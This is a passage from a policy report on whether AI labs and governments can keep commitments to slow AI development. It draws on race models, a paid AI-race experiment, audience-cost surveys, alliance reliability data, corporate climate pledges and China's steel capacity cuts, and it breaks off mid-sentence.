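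Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, a leader facing a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down first than by racing immediately, so it races. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g were 0.9, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and much smaller dangers would be enough to make pacing last.

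Firms can sustain pacing here without a court or an inspector. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks away. This threat works only if they see a breach in time. Suppose a firm can hide new models for six months before release and safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that cheated could then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacted. Between the thresholds, pacing lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting on unreleased models.

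### One director instead of many labs

A government could reduce the number of competitors by taking over AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a single American project might control so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

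Under Gan's formula, such a director would lower the risk at home. With only one lab (N = 1), there is no race, and the lab requires the same reduction in danger as the common rule does. In the three-lab example, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. But a market-driven system would get the same result if a law bound every lab to a common pace. The benefit comes from controlling every lab's speed, which a government can do without owning or merging the companies. Chinese officials already have much of this power over the country's private labs, while the United States would need new legislation or an agreement that competition law allowed. These calculations all assume that whoever sets the pace keeps to it.

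A government that directs its own country's labs does not control rivals abroad, and may make the race against them more bitter. For four labs, two in each country, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ equal to 1, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Merging them into two national projects would remove the danger if enmity stayed the same. But if each government considered the other's victory as bad as a disaster, enmity would rise to 1 and the risk would return to 50 per cent. Governments might well take this view, since some analysts believe that the first country to develop such AI could dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns against this kind of contest and argues that China does not yet appear determined to race.

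A country that slows only its own AI development can increase the danger worldwide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, some domestic limits reduce the leader's own risk but raise the total risk, because they slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up and its models are very capable. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would take about 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

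Reciprocal restraint is easier with only two large players. In Gan's model of competing labs, when three labs are nearly level, rivals slow down in response to one lab's restraint only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. With five labs, it must be worth more than 15 times what each would keep, but with two, the rival always slows down at least a little. If the same model applied to two governments, each would have more reason to expect the other to respond to its restraint than one of five companies would have to expect this of its rivals.

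The goals of whoever directs AI development matter as much as the number of competitors. Firms in these models lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. A government that cared about its whole population would therefore be more cautious than a company, but one that cared mainly about military power, or needed results quickly, might not be. In Gan's table, even a common rule leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe if it can delay the finish by at most a year.

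Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government running a cautious project alongside private companies can encourage them to take more care. They also find that giving each company more resources makes the race safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. A government that merged its labs and gave them plenty of computing power could therefore improve safety, while one that subsidised a crowded market could reduce it.

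Equal access to computing power can make restraint between countries harder. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time, because computing power keeps growing during a pause. A secret project can then overtake sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. In the example, the countries would no longer have enough reason to cooperate after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start.

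When labs can hide their progress, market-driven systems can probably make more credible commitments to foreign rivals. A state that directs its labs can see inside them, so it can stop them from cheating on one another. But foreign governments already struggle to see inside Chinese labs, and they would struggle to see inside a secret national project too. Washington might therefore reasonably worry that a Chinese slowdown was only for show. Beijing would have the same worry about an American national project kept secret on security grounds.

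Secrecy also affects whether rivals believe the other side would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that would each rather stop if the other did, but suspect their rival may be a fanatic who never will. When trust is high enough, the chance that they race forever becomes very small. At intermediate levels, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and better monitoring can at first make stopping harder, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When trust is low, they always race until disaster strikes, even if neither is a fanatic.

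## Experiments on racing and on breaking public promises

The race models assume that companies and governments calculate what each choice will earn them and act accordingly. People often behave differently, so two researchers paid volunteers to play a simplified AI race. Political scientists have also run survey experiments on audience costs, in which members of the public judge a leader who goes back on a public statement. The race experiment concerns how tempting it is to abandon restraint, while the surveys examine one of the penalties for doing so.

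### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company competing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time.

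In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also brought higher immediate earnings, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

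Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Unless the maximum risk is small, two players can expect to earn more if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always choose Safe can each expect 9 units from the rounds plus half the prize, or 59. Two players who always choose Unsafe can each expect 18 units plus half the prize, or 68, but may then lose it all. Allowing for that risk, each can expect about 61 units when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent.

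Players still chose Unsafe most of the time. From the second round onwards, they did so 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 and that their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they raced, but the results supported neither prediction.

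The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after players had not behaved as the original model predicted. The drop of about eight points between that group and the others is weak evidence that people respond to danger. It is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in an analysis that controls for players' backgrounds and for the influence of paired players on each other. The groups also took part at different times and differed in make-up, with South Africans accounting for 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

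A rival's last move predicted a player's next one much better. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Some of this may not be imitation, since two reckless people paired by chance will each often choose Unsafe after the other does, even if neither is reacting. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimate shrank by more than half and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

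There is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

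Players who opened with Unsafe had about a third higher odds of choosing it later, though this link also became borderline once the analysis included the rival's behaviour. The findings on rivals, race position and first moves are all exploratory, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing. Another team would need to replicate these findings before they could count as strong evidence.

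The rules of the game would also have given players a strong reason to break a simple promise always to be safe. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, this player has about a 7 per cent chance of a setback and earns about 103 units on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

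Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always choosing Safe was never an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move, which resembles the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If players had followed these incentives closely, they would have almost never chosen Unsafe in the 90 per cent group. In practice, people raced far more than was in their own interest, so the conditions under which firms could sustain pacing in theory may not be enough for the people who run them to do so.

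The experiment did not involve promises. Players could not talk, sign an agreement or pay an inspector, though each saw the other's previous choice, which is more than rival AI laboratories usually see. Every player had a rival, so the results don't show how much of the recklessness came from competition. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while in Gan's race model a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins them all. No one played a government that could order both companies to choose Safe, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a state-directed system.

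### Public reactions to leaders who back down

Most survey experiments on audience costs follow the design in Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). American respondents read that one country had invaded its neighbour. Some then read that the president had stayed out of the conflict, and others that the president had threatened to send troops but had not sent them. The survey assigned these stories at random, so a difference in respondents' opinions must come from the empty threat.

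The empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points. The increase grew with the president's involvement and reached 32 points when American troops had fought and suffered casualties before the retreat. When asked why they disapproved, 72 per cent of respondents answered that the president had said one thing and done another.

A safety commitment is often a promise to hold back, whereas a threat is a promise to act. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested both kinds of promise with 2,226 Americans recruited online in 2014. Approval was 41 per cent among respondents who read that the president had said the United States would stay out of a war and then sent troops, compared with 53 per cent among those who read that the president had threatened to intervene and then did so. This 12-point penalty was about half the 22 points that a president lost for an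 empty threat.

Levy and colleagues also told some respondents that the president had changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed. This excuse reduced the penalty for breaking the promise to stay out from 12 points to 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Presidents who used the same excuse for not carrying out a threat were 14 points more popular than presidents who had stayed out from the start.

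A government that wanted to drop a limit on AI could easily find such an excuse. It could announce, for example, that its spies had discovered a secret foreign project, and outsiders might have no way to check the claim. If the public reacted as these respondents did, the penalty would be smallest in a close race, when the government had most to gain from breaking its promise.

Breaking a more precise promise might be harder to excuse. Levy and colleagues suggest that leaders lose more support over empty threats than over broken promises to stay out partly because the threat specified what would trigger military action, whereas respondents may have taken the promise to mean only "for now". The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, precise promises would bind leaders more tightly, as they do companies that can be sued.

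Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, repeated Tomz's experiment in 2014 with 3,261 Chinese adults, replacing the president with the Chinese government. An empty threat raised disapproval by 12 points, not far below the American figure. But the Chinese government lost mostly people who would otherwise have been neutral, while the American president lost supporters. Approval in China fell by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Retreating after Chinese soldiers had been killed or wounded raised disapproval by 13 points, compared with 32 in the United States.

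Li and Chen worried that a story written for Americans might not make sense in China, whose government officially opposes intervening in other countries, so in 2015 they gave 2,114 other adults a story about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7 points higher when Beijing promised peacekeepers and sent none than when it promised nothing, and 10 points higher when it sent them and withdrew them halfway through. Of those who disapproved and explained why, 62 per cent mentioned damage to China's international reputation and credibility. This is the best evidence in these surveys that Chinese citizens mind when their government breaks a promise to cooperate with other countries, although the promise was still to do something rather than to refrain from something.

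| Study | Country | What the government did | Change in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomz | United States | Threatened an invader, then did nothing | −12 |
| Levy and colleagues | United States | Threatened an invader, then did nothing | −22 |
| Levy and colleagues | United States | Promised to stay out of a war, then sent troops | −12 |
| Levy and colleagues | United States | Did the same, citing new information | −2 |
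| Li and Chen | China | Threatened an invader, then did nothing | −4 |
| Li and Chen | China | Promised peacekeepers, then sent none | −9 |
| Li and Chen | China | Sent peacekeepers, then withdrew them early | −11 |

The two American estimates for the same empty threat differ by 10 points, more than the gap between Tomz's result and the Chinese one. The surveys therefore don't show whether Chinese leaders lose less public support than American leaders when they make empty threats. The Chinese respondents were also younger, better educated and more urban than the population, and some people may hesitate to criticize their government in a survey. Li and Chen thought this hesitation was a minor problem, since about 41 per cent of respondents in the invasion experiment disapproved of what the government had done.

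### How Chinese leaders can soften the cost

Vague language protects a leader in China too. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments there about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. They approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out. Approval also rose when the government presented restraint as the way to succeed later, or appealed to a shared history of injustice by foreigners.

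Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, looked for ways China's leaders could make a concession acceptable to the public. Their 2015 survey in China described a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval of a concession rose above its baseline when the leader used economic sanctions instead of force, described China as a peaceful nation, pointed to the cost of war for China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell below the baseline when the leader gave way to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

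The same arguments might help a Chinese leader win support for a slowdown in AI, presented as protecting the country's development or as a Chinese contribution to an agreement under the United Nations. A slowdown that looked like surrender to American pressure would probably be unpopular, and few people would punish a leader for abandoning a policy they had never wanted. Public threats from Washington could therefore make a Chinese promise harder to obtain and easier to break. Economic pressure might have a different effect from military threats, though, and AI probably stirs weaker feelings than a conflict with Japan.

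### From disapproval to punishment

Researchers told respondents what the government had promised and what it then did. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the surveys therefore measure part of the penalty for a detected breach. A secret training run is much harder to notice than a failure to send troops, and the public might not understand why it mattered. The scenarios were also about war and peacekeeping, where people have strong views on national honour. Respondents might care less about a broken promise to limit computing power, unless they thought the limit protected them.

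The surveys are about governments, so they are not direct evidence of what happens to a company that breaks its word. A chief executive does not need the general public's approval, and customers may keep paying for a product even if they dislike the company's behaviour. The penalties companies fear come from staff, courts and investors, whom these researchers did not study.

Disapproval also has to reach people who can act on it. American voters can remove a president who seeks another term, or punish the president's party at the next election, although a broken promise about AI would compete with every other issue on the ballot. Chinese citizens have no such vote. Party officials could remove a leader, but the closest evidence suggests they may disapprove less than the public when a leader backs down. In Li and Chen's invasion experiment, backing down raised disapproval by about 6 points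 among Communist Party members and 11 points among everyone else. These were ordinary members, though, and the few hundred people at the top may have very different views.

Li and Chen asked some of the respondents who disapproved what they would do. About 52 per cent said they would forward posts on the internet, 23 per cent would write their own comments and 24 per cent would do nothing. Li and Chen argue that the government has reason to pay attention, because it monitors social media and fears that complaints will turn into protests. But 2013 research they cite found that Chinese censors tolerated even explicit criticism of leaders while removing posts that might bring people together to protest. A Chinese leader who broke a promise about AI might therefore face many complaints but no organized public demand to keep it.

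## Statistical studies of promises kept by governments and companies

The surveys measured how people judge broken promises. Other researchers have counted how often governments and companies keep their promises, mostly by studying military alliances for governments and environmental pledges for companies. None of these promises concerns AI, but like AI safety commitments, they can become burdensome to keep after the government or company has benefited from making them.

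### How often allies keep their word

Alliances are a useful test because governments put their promises in writing and wars show whether they keep them. Most of the treaties in these studies commit a government to help if someone attacks its ally, though some commit it only to stay neutral or hold talks.

Estimates of how often governments keep their promises to allies vary widely, largely because researchers count differently. Studies in the 1980s found that countries joined their allies' wars about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell's *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) pointed out that many treaties did not require this. Some applied only to attacks by a particular enemy or in a particular region. The paper compared what each government did with what it had signed, and found that governments kept 74.5 per cent of their promises between 1816 and 1945.

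Whether a promise counts as kept can depend heavily on its wording. In the treaty that founded the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, the United States limited its promise to cases of communist aggression. The treaty therefore did not oblige it to help Pakistan in its 1971 war with India, although a separate 1959 agreement did commit it to Pakistan's defence. A pause pledge from an AI company raises the same difficulty. An observer who ignores the pledge's conditions might record a broken promise where there was none, but applying them might mean counting a promise as kept when it required almost nothing.

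The record looks worse once it includes the decades after the Second World War. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for Norway's defence research institute, describes work by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann covering 1816 to 2003. They found that governments honoured 50 per cent of their alliance commitments and 41 per cent of their promises to defend an ally. By their count, the United States has not honoured any such promise since 1945.

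Storm doubts that this describes American behaviour well. The method includes only alliances that faced a war between states, so an alliance that deterred every attacker never enters the data. It also counts help only if the ally joined the fighting. During the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys toward islands that China was shelling. Taiwan kept the islands, but the crisis counts as a failure in the data because the United States did not go to war.

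Attackers probably also prefer victims whose allies look unlikely to help. If so, the alliances tested by war are less reliable than the rest, and 50 per cent underestimates the reliability of alliances in general.

### Which governments abandon their allies

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that governments kept about three-quarters of their wartime commitments. Governments were more likely to break a promise if their country's power or political institutions had changed since they made it. Great powers and non-democracies, which Leeds expected to suffer less for breaking promises, also broke them more often. China is both, so this result makes its promises look less credible. The United States is also a great power, which offsets some of the advantage it has as a democracy.

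A change of leader is one of the most common reasons for a government's interests to change. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They tested whether governments were more likely to end alliances before the agreed date after a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader, as when a party backed by trade unions replaces one backed by landowners. Early exits were more likely after such a change in non-democracies, but the change made no difference in democracies.

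This finding is surprising because democracies replace their leaders so often. The 2023 American executive order on AI, for example, did not survive a change of president. But an alliance is usually a treaty, which an American president can ratify only with the Senate's consent. The study therefore gives reason to expect an American AI treaty to outlast a change of government, but not an executive order or a summit statement.

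For China, the result concerns a change of leader, which has not happened since Xi Jinping took power in 2012. A Chinese promise to limit AI might be fairly stable while he remains in power, and much less stable under a successor who relied on different supporters. Xi's government can also change its position, as it has done on AI regulation.

Non-democracies differ from one another too. In *Can You Trust a Dictator*, Chyzh (2014) compared how different types of non-democracy signed international treaties and complied with them. She concluded that the constraints that make a government credible may not be unique to democracies, and that earlier studies may have found a democratic advantage because they grouped all other governments together. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Mattes and Rodríguez similarly expected autocracies to cooperate better if their leaders answered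 to somebody, could not easily reverse policy and governed fairly openly. Using records of events between countries, they found that one-party states cooperated more than regimes built around one person. Their measure of cooperation is broader than promise-keeping because it includes friendly acts that nobody had promised.

China is a one-party state, which counts in its favour here, but power has become more concentrated in its leader since the period that most of these data cover. Its alliances offer little direct evidence, because it has only one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has dozens of treaty allies.

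Autocracies also seem to keep some kinds of promises well. In investment treaties, governments promise to treat foreign companies fairly and let them take disputes to international arbitrators. By 2013, investors had brought 15 such cases against Canada and none against Belarus. This may be partly because a country with few foreign investors has few potential claimants. But an autocrat who wants foreign investment also has good reason to treat investors well, even without elections or independent courts.

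### Whether democratic threats are more believable

Many political scientists used to think that audience costs gave democracies a general advantage in credibility. Statistical studies appeared to confirm this by showing that democracies did better in international disputes.

The main challenge came from Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*. They re-examined the two data sets that researchers had used most often, one of military confrontations between states and the other of international crises. These contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. For example, a country could be recorded as the winner of a dispute because it had won the war, even though having to fight suggests that its threats had failed. Downes and Sechser called the evidence for democratic credibility "surprisingly weak". Using a data set that Sechser had built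 to record threats demanding that another country do something, they found that threats from democracies worked no more often than threats from other governments.

This is consistent with the findings on alliances. Leeds measured whether governments did what they had promised, while Downes and Sechser measured whether a threatened country gave in, which also depends on what that country believed and how much it stood to lose. Democracies could therefore be better at keeping promises even if their threats are no more effective.

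Their result does weaken the argument that foreign governments should believe American leaders because American voters will hold them to their word. Potter and Baum suggest that this argument may apply to only some democracies. In 35 years of military disputes, they found that threats by democracies are credible only where the political opposition is strong and the news media reach most of the public, since voters must learn of a failure before they can punish it. Even in the United States, a promise to limit AI training could lack this credibility. If both parties favoured racing ahead, neither would have much reason to draw attention to a breach.

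### Why high compliance can mislead

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that compliance with treaties is often high because they require little more than states would have done without them. Downs and his co-authors accepted that states comply with most of their treaties, usually without much enforcement, but disputed other scholars' conclusion that enforcement was unimportant.

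They described this in terms of the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it moves states away from what they would otherwise have done. A shallow agreement needs no enforcement because cheating brings no benefit. A deep one gives each state more to gain from cheating, so it needs stronger penalties. We therefore cannot judge whether states would obey deep treaties from evidence that they obey shallow ones.

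A high compliance rate can overstate how much a treaty restrains its signatories. Suppose that 100 countries sign a treaty against training AI models above a certain size, and 90 comply. If 85 of those 90 have no company able to train such a model, the treaty could have restrained only the other 15 signatories. Five of those 15 complied, so the treaty restrained at most a third of them, and possibly fewer, because some of the five might have held back without it.

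This is a serious problem for anyone comparing the Chinese and American records on AI, because nobody can directly observe what each government would have done if it had promised nothing.

The study of leadership changes partly avoids this problem. A government may sign an alliance because it already wants to defend the other country, but its successor did not choose the alliance and may want something different. If the successor keeps it anyway, the promise may be part of the reason. Rival parties in democracies may also tend to agree about their allies, whereas the Biden and Trump administrations disagreed sharply on AI.

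### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

Researchers can make comparisons more easily when they study companies, because they can compare firms that made a promise with competitors that did not. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, made this comparison for Responsible Care, a programme that the main trade association of the American chemical industry started in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

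Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which set out more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, worker safety and relations with the public. It did not say how much any company should reduce its pollution, so companies set their own targets. They also assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by their chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but never had.

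King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and they gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They estimated each factory's expected emissions from its size and type of production, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. They counted a firm as improving if its factories became cleaner relative to similar ones.

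Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members, by a small but statistically significant margin of about a ninth of a standard deviation per year. King and Lenox also looked at total emissions, without comparing firms to their sector. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two.

The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down. Members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture. To allow for this, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, and the apparent slowdown was no longer statistically significant. This is a weak test because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully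 at the start, or have already made the easiest cuts.

Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members in 1990. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier firms had more to gain from belonging, because outsiders could not tell which members were making an effort and the good reputation of some protected the rest. AI companies that sign the same voluntary accord might benefit in this way, since a signature from the most careful laboratory makes the others look better.

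The industry later changed the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that many use third parties to check compliance. The September accord between Trump and the AI companies promises outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years, but nobody has promised to penalize a company that fails one.

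### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Companies' climate targets resemble a pause pledge more than management codes do, because they name a result and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from CDP, an organization that collects climate information from companies, and kept only targets that lasted more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24 per cent.

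Of these companies, 633 (61 per cent) reported that they had met their targets and 88 (8 per cent) reported that they had missed them. The other 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on their targets without saying that they had met them. Finnair, for example, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements that year and announced two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

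Many of the companies that stopped reporting were probably hiding a failure, though some may have replaced their target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues found that 63 per cent of those whose results they could calculate from reported emissions would have missed the target. The pandemic does not explain why companies stopped reporting, since only 15 per cent of them did so in 2020 itself. If 63 per cent is right for the whole group, about 200 companies dropped a target that they would have missed, more than twice as many as admitted missing one.

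Only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets received any media coverage for it, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. No news story covered a target that had disappeared. Jiang and colleagues also found no significant penalty, on average, in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or rating agencies' environmental scores. One rating agency did mark down companies that had missed unambitious targets.

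However, the companies' environmental ratings and media coverage had improved after they announced the targets. A pause pledge is vulnerable because it has the same pattern of early benefits and late costs. In the earlier rule, p × F ≥ G, the chance of detection (p) was low and the penalty (F) was close to zero.

Shares in two of the companies that made the news fell over the twelve trading days around the headlines, FedEx's by about 4 per cent and Kraft Heinz's by about 6 per cent, relative to what the market's movements would have predicted. Two cases are too few to show that the headlines caused the falls. If they did, investors punished companies that admitted failure but not those that kept quiet.

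Results also differed between countries:

| Where the company is based | Companies | Met target | Missed target | Stopped reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 152 | 16 | 47 |
| European Union | 257 | 153 | 14 | 90 |
| China | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All countries | 1,041 | 633 | 88 | 320 |

American companies did better than European ones, at 71 per cent against 60 per cent, although Europe regulates emissions more strictly. In countries that require companies to publish environmental information, 34 per cent of targets disappeared, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when more people are watching, a company may prefer to drop a target rather than miss it. Alternatively, companies in countries without such rules may exaggerate their success. Targets disappeared less often where the press was freer.

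For AI, this suggests that a law requiring companies to report on their safety commitments could lead some to withdraw the commitments instead. The law would need to stop companies from quietly withdrawing commitments, or at least require them to explain why they did so.

### Comparing governments with companies

No one appears to have measured governments' and companies' promises on a single scale. Companies met 61 per cent of their climate targets and governments honoured 50 per cent of their alliances, but this does not show that companies are more trustworthy. Honouring an alliance can mean going to war, while a climate target may require only a cheaper source of electricity. Companies also chose their own targets and reported their own results. The problem that Downs and his co-authors identified in governments' promises applies as much to companies, which can promise cuts they already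 expect to make.

King and Lenox's study comes closest to showing what difference a promise made, because it compares firms that made one with firms that did not. It suggests that a voluntary programme with no penalties changed very little. The alliance studies have no such comparison group, but their findings point in a similar direction, because governments were more likely to abandon allies when their own circumstances had changed. In both cases, a promise was a poor guide to behaviour once the promiser's interests had changed and nobody could penalise a breach.

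Broken alliances are public, but almost nobody noticed when hundreds of companies dropped their climate targets. A broken promise to limit AI training would be harder to notice than a broken alliance, even if a government made the promise, so alliance data may make governments look more reliable than they would be on AI.

The political science studies also compare democracies with autocracies rather than market-driven with state-directed systems, and the company data come mostly from market economies. Leeds's work gives some reason to trust an American treaty more than a Chinese one, particularly over a period long enough for the leadership to change. It doesn't cover promises from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be better compared with Responsible Care.

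The evidence is weakest on whether state direction makes companies keep their promises, because four Chinese companies in a sample of more than a thousand are far too few to tell. If it wanted to, the Chinese government could impose the penalties that Responsible Care lacked by ordering a laboratory to comply and replacing its managers if it refused. But King and Lenox cite the American nuclear industry as an example of self-regulation that worked, and there a federal regulator backed the industry's own inspectors. A market-driven system can therefore impose penalties too, if its government is willing to use them.

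## Past cases of state-imposed limits on technology

Since 2010 the Chinese government has used its power over companies and local officials, with mixed results, to limit steelmaking, bitcoin mining, coal plant construction abroad and production of an ozone-destroying gas.

Governments also make promises to each other that no higher authority can enforce. The Soviet Union promised in 1972 to give up biological weapons, and China promised in 2015 not to steal foreign companies' secrets by hacking. To keep such a promise, a government has to restrain its own scientists, soldiers and spies.

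### Steel mills that had already stopped

In 2015 China's steel mills could make about 1.2 billion tonnes a year but used less than 70 per cent of that capacity. Early the next year the government promised to close 45 million tonnes of capacity by December and 100 to 150 million tonnes within three to five years. *China's Capacity Reduction Reform and Its Impact on Producer Prices* (Chen, Ding and Mano, 2018) puts the longer target at 8 to 12 per cent of total capacity. The leadership had its own reasons for wanting the cuts, since about half of the country's steel companies were losing money, the industry was deep in debt, and smoke from the mills polluted Beijing.

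The local governments that had to close steel mills mostly wanted to keep them open, because closures reduced local growth and tax revenue and could cause unrest (Qi, 2017, *China's Industrial De-Capacity Campaign (I)*). By the end of July 2016, local governments had completed only 47 per cent of the year's target for cutting steel capacity. Beijing then sent ten investigation teams to the most important provinces, and local governments reported meeting the target before the year ended.

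Keeping a mill open became more tempting as the campaign went on. The price of rebar, the steel rods that reinforce concrete, rose 77 per cent in 2016, according to Shine's *China's steel output gains in 2016* (2017). That August, Fortune's *China's directive on steel and coal capacity cuts worries local officials* (2016) reported that an official admitted that rising prices had weakened local governments' resolve. Chen and colleagues attribute at most about 40 per cent of the price rise to the cuts and most of the rest to growing demand. Still, any limit that works makes the product scarcer, so a producer gains more by breaking it as others obey.

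Many Chinese officials seem to have met their targets for cutting capacity by counting mills that had already stopped. The State Council's *Severe punishment awaits cheaters in cutting overcapacity* (2016) lists this among the main ways of cheating. Of the 85 million tonnes of steel capacity cut in 2016, 73 per cent was already idle, according to Greenpeace East Asia's *Despite claims of cuts, China sees steel operating capacity increase in 2016* (2017). Mills also restarted idle plant and opened new plant, so operating capacity grew by an estimated 36.5 million tonnes. These figures are rough. The published parts do not quite add up to the total, and within three weeks the consultancy that compiled them said that some of its definitions and calculations were inaccurate. But a Chinese industry researcher quoted by Shine also said that most of the cuts came from idle furnaces.

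China's government punished both companies and officials over violations of its steel capacity cuts. The State Council's *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016) describes a company in Jiangsu province that had illegally made up to 175,000 tonnes of low-quality steel. Inspectors following up the case found 63 more substandard producers in the province, with a combined capacity of 12.33 million tonnes. The government disciplined 111 officials there and 20 in Hebei, the province around Beijing that makes about a quarter of China's steel. Two vice-governors were among those punished, but one received a demerit and the other a warning, mild penalties for missing a national priority.

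The campaign was more successful against illegal mills that melted scrap metal. These had more than 100 million tonnes of capacity in 2016 and made about 40 million tonnes of steel, according to *Steel Industry Policies under the Xi Jinping Administration and Their Implications* (2018). Trade figures suggest that many of them did close. Chen and colleagues report that China's exports of scrap steel jumped from about 1,000 tonnes in 2016 to 2.2 million tonnes in 2017, as one would expect if the mills that used to buy the scrap had closed. The trade figures are better evidence than a provincial report because they did not come from the officials who closed the mills.

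By the end of 2018 the government had reportedly met its upper target of 150 million tonnes, two years early. Yet China was making more steel than before:

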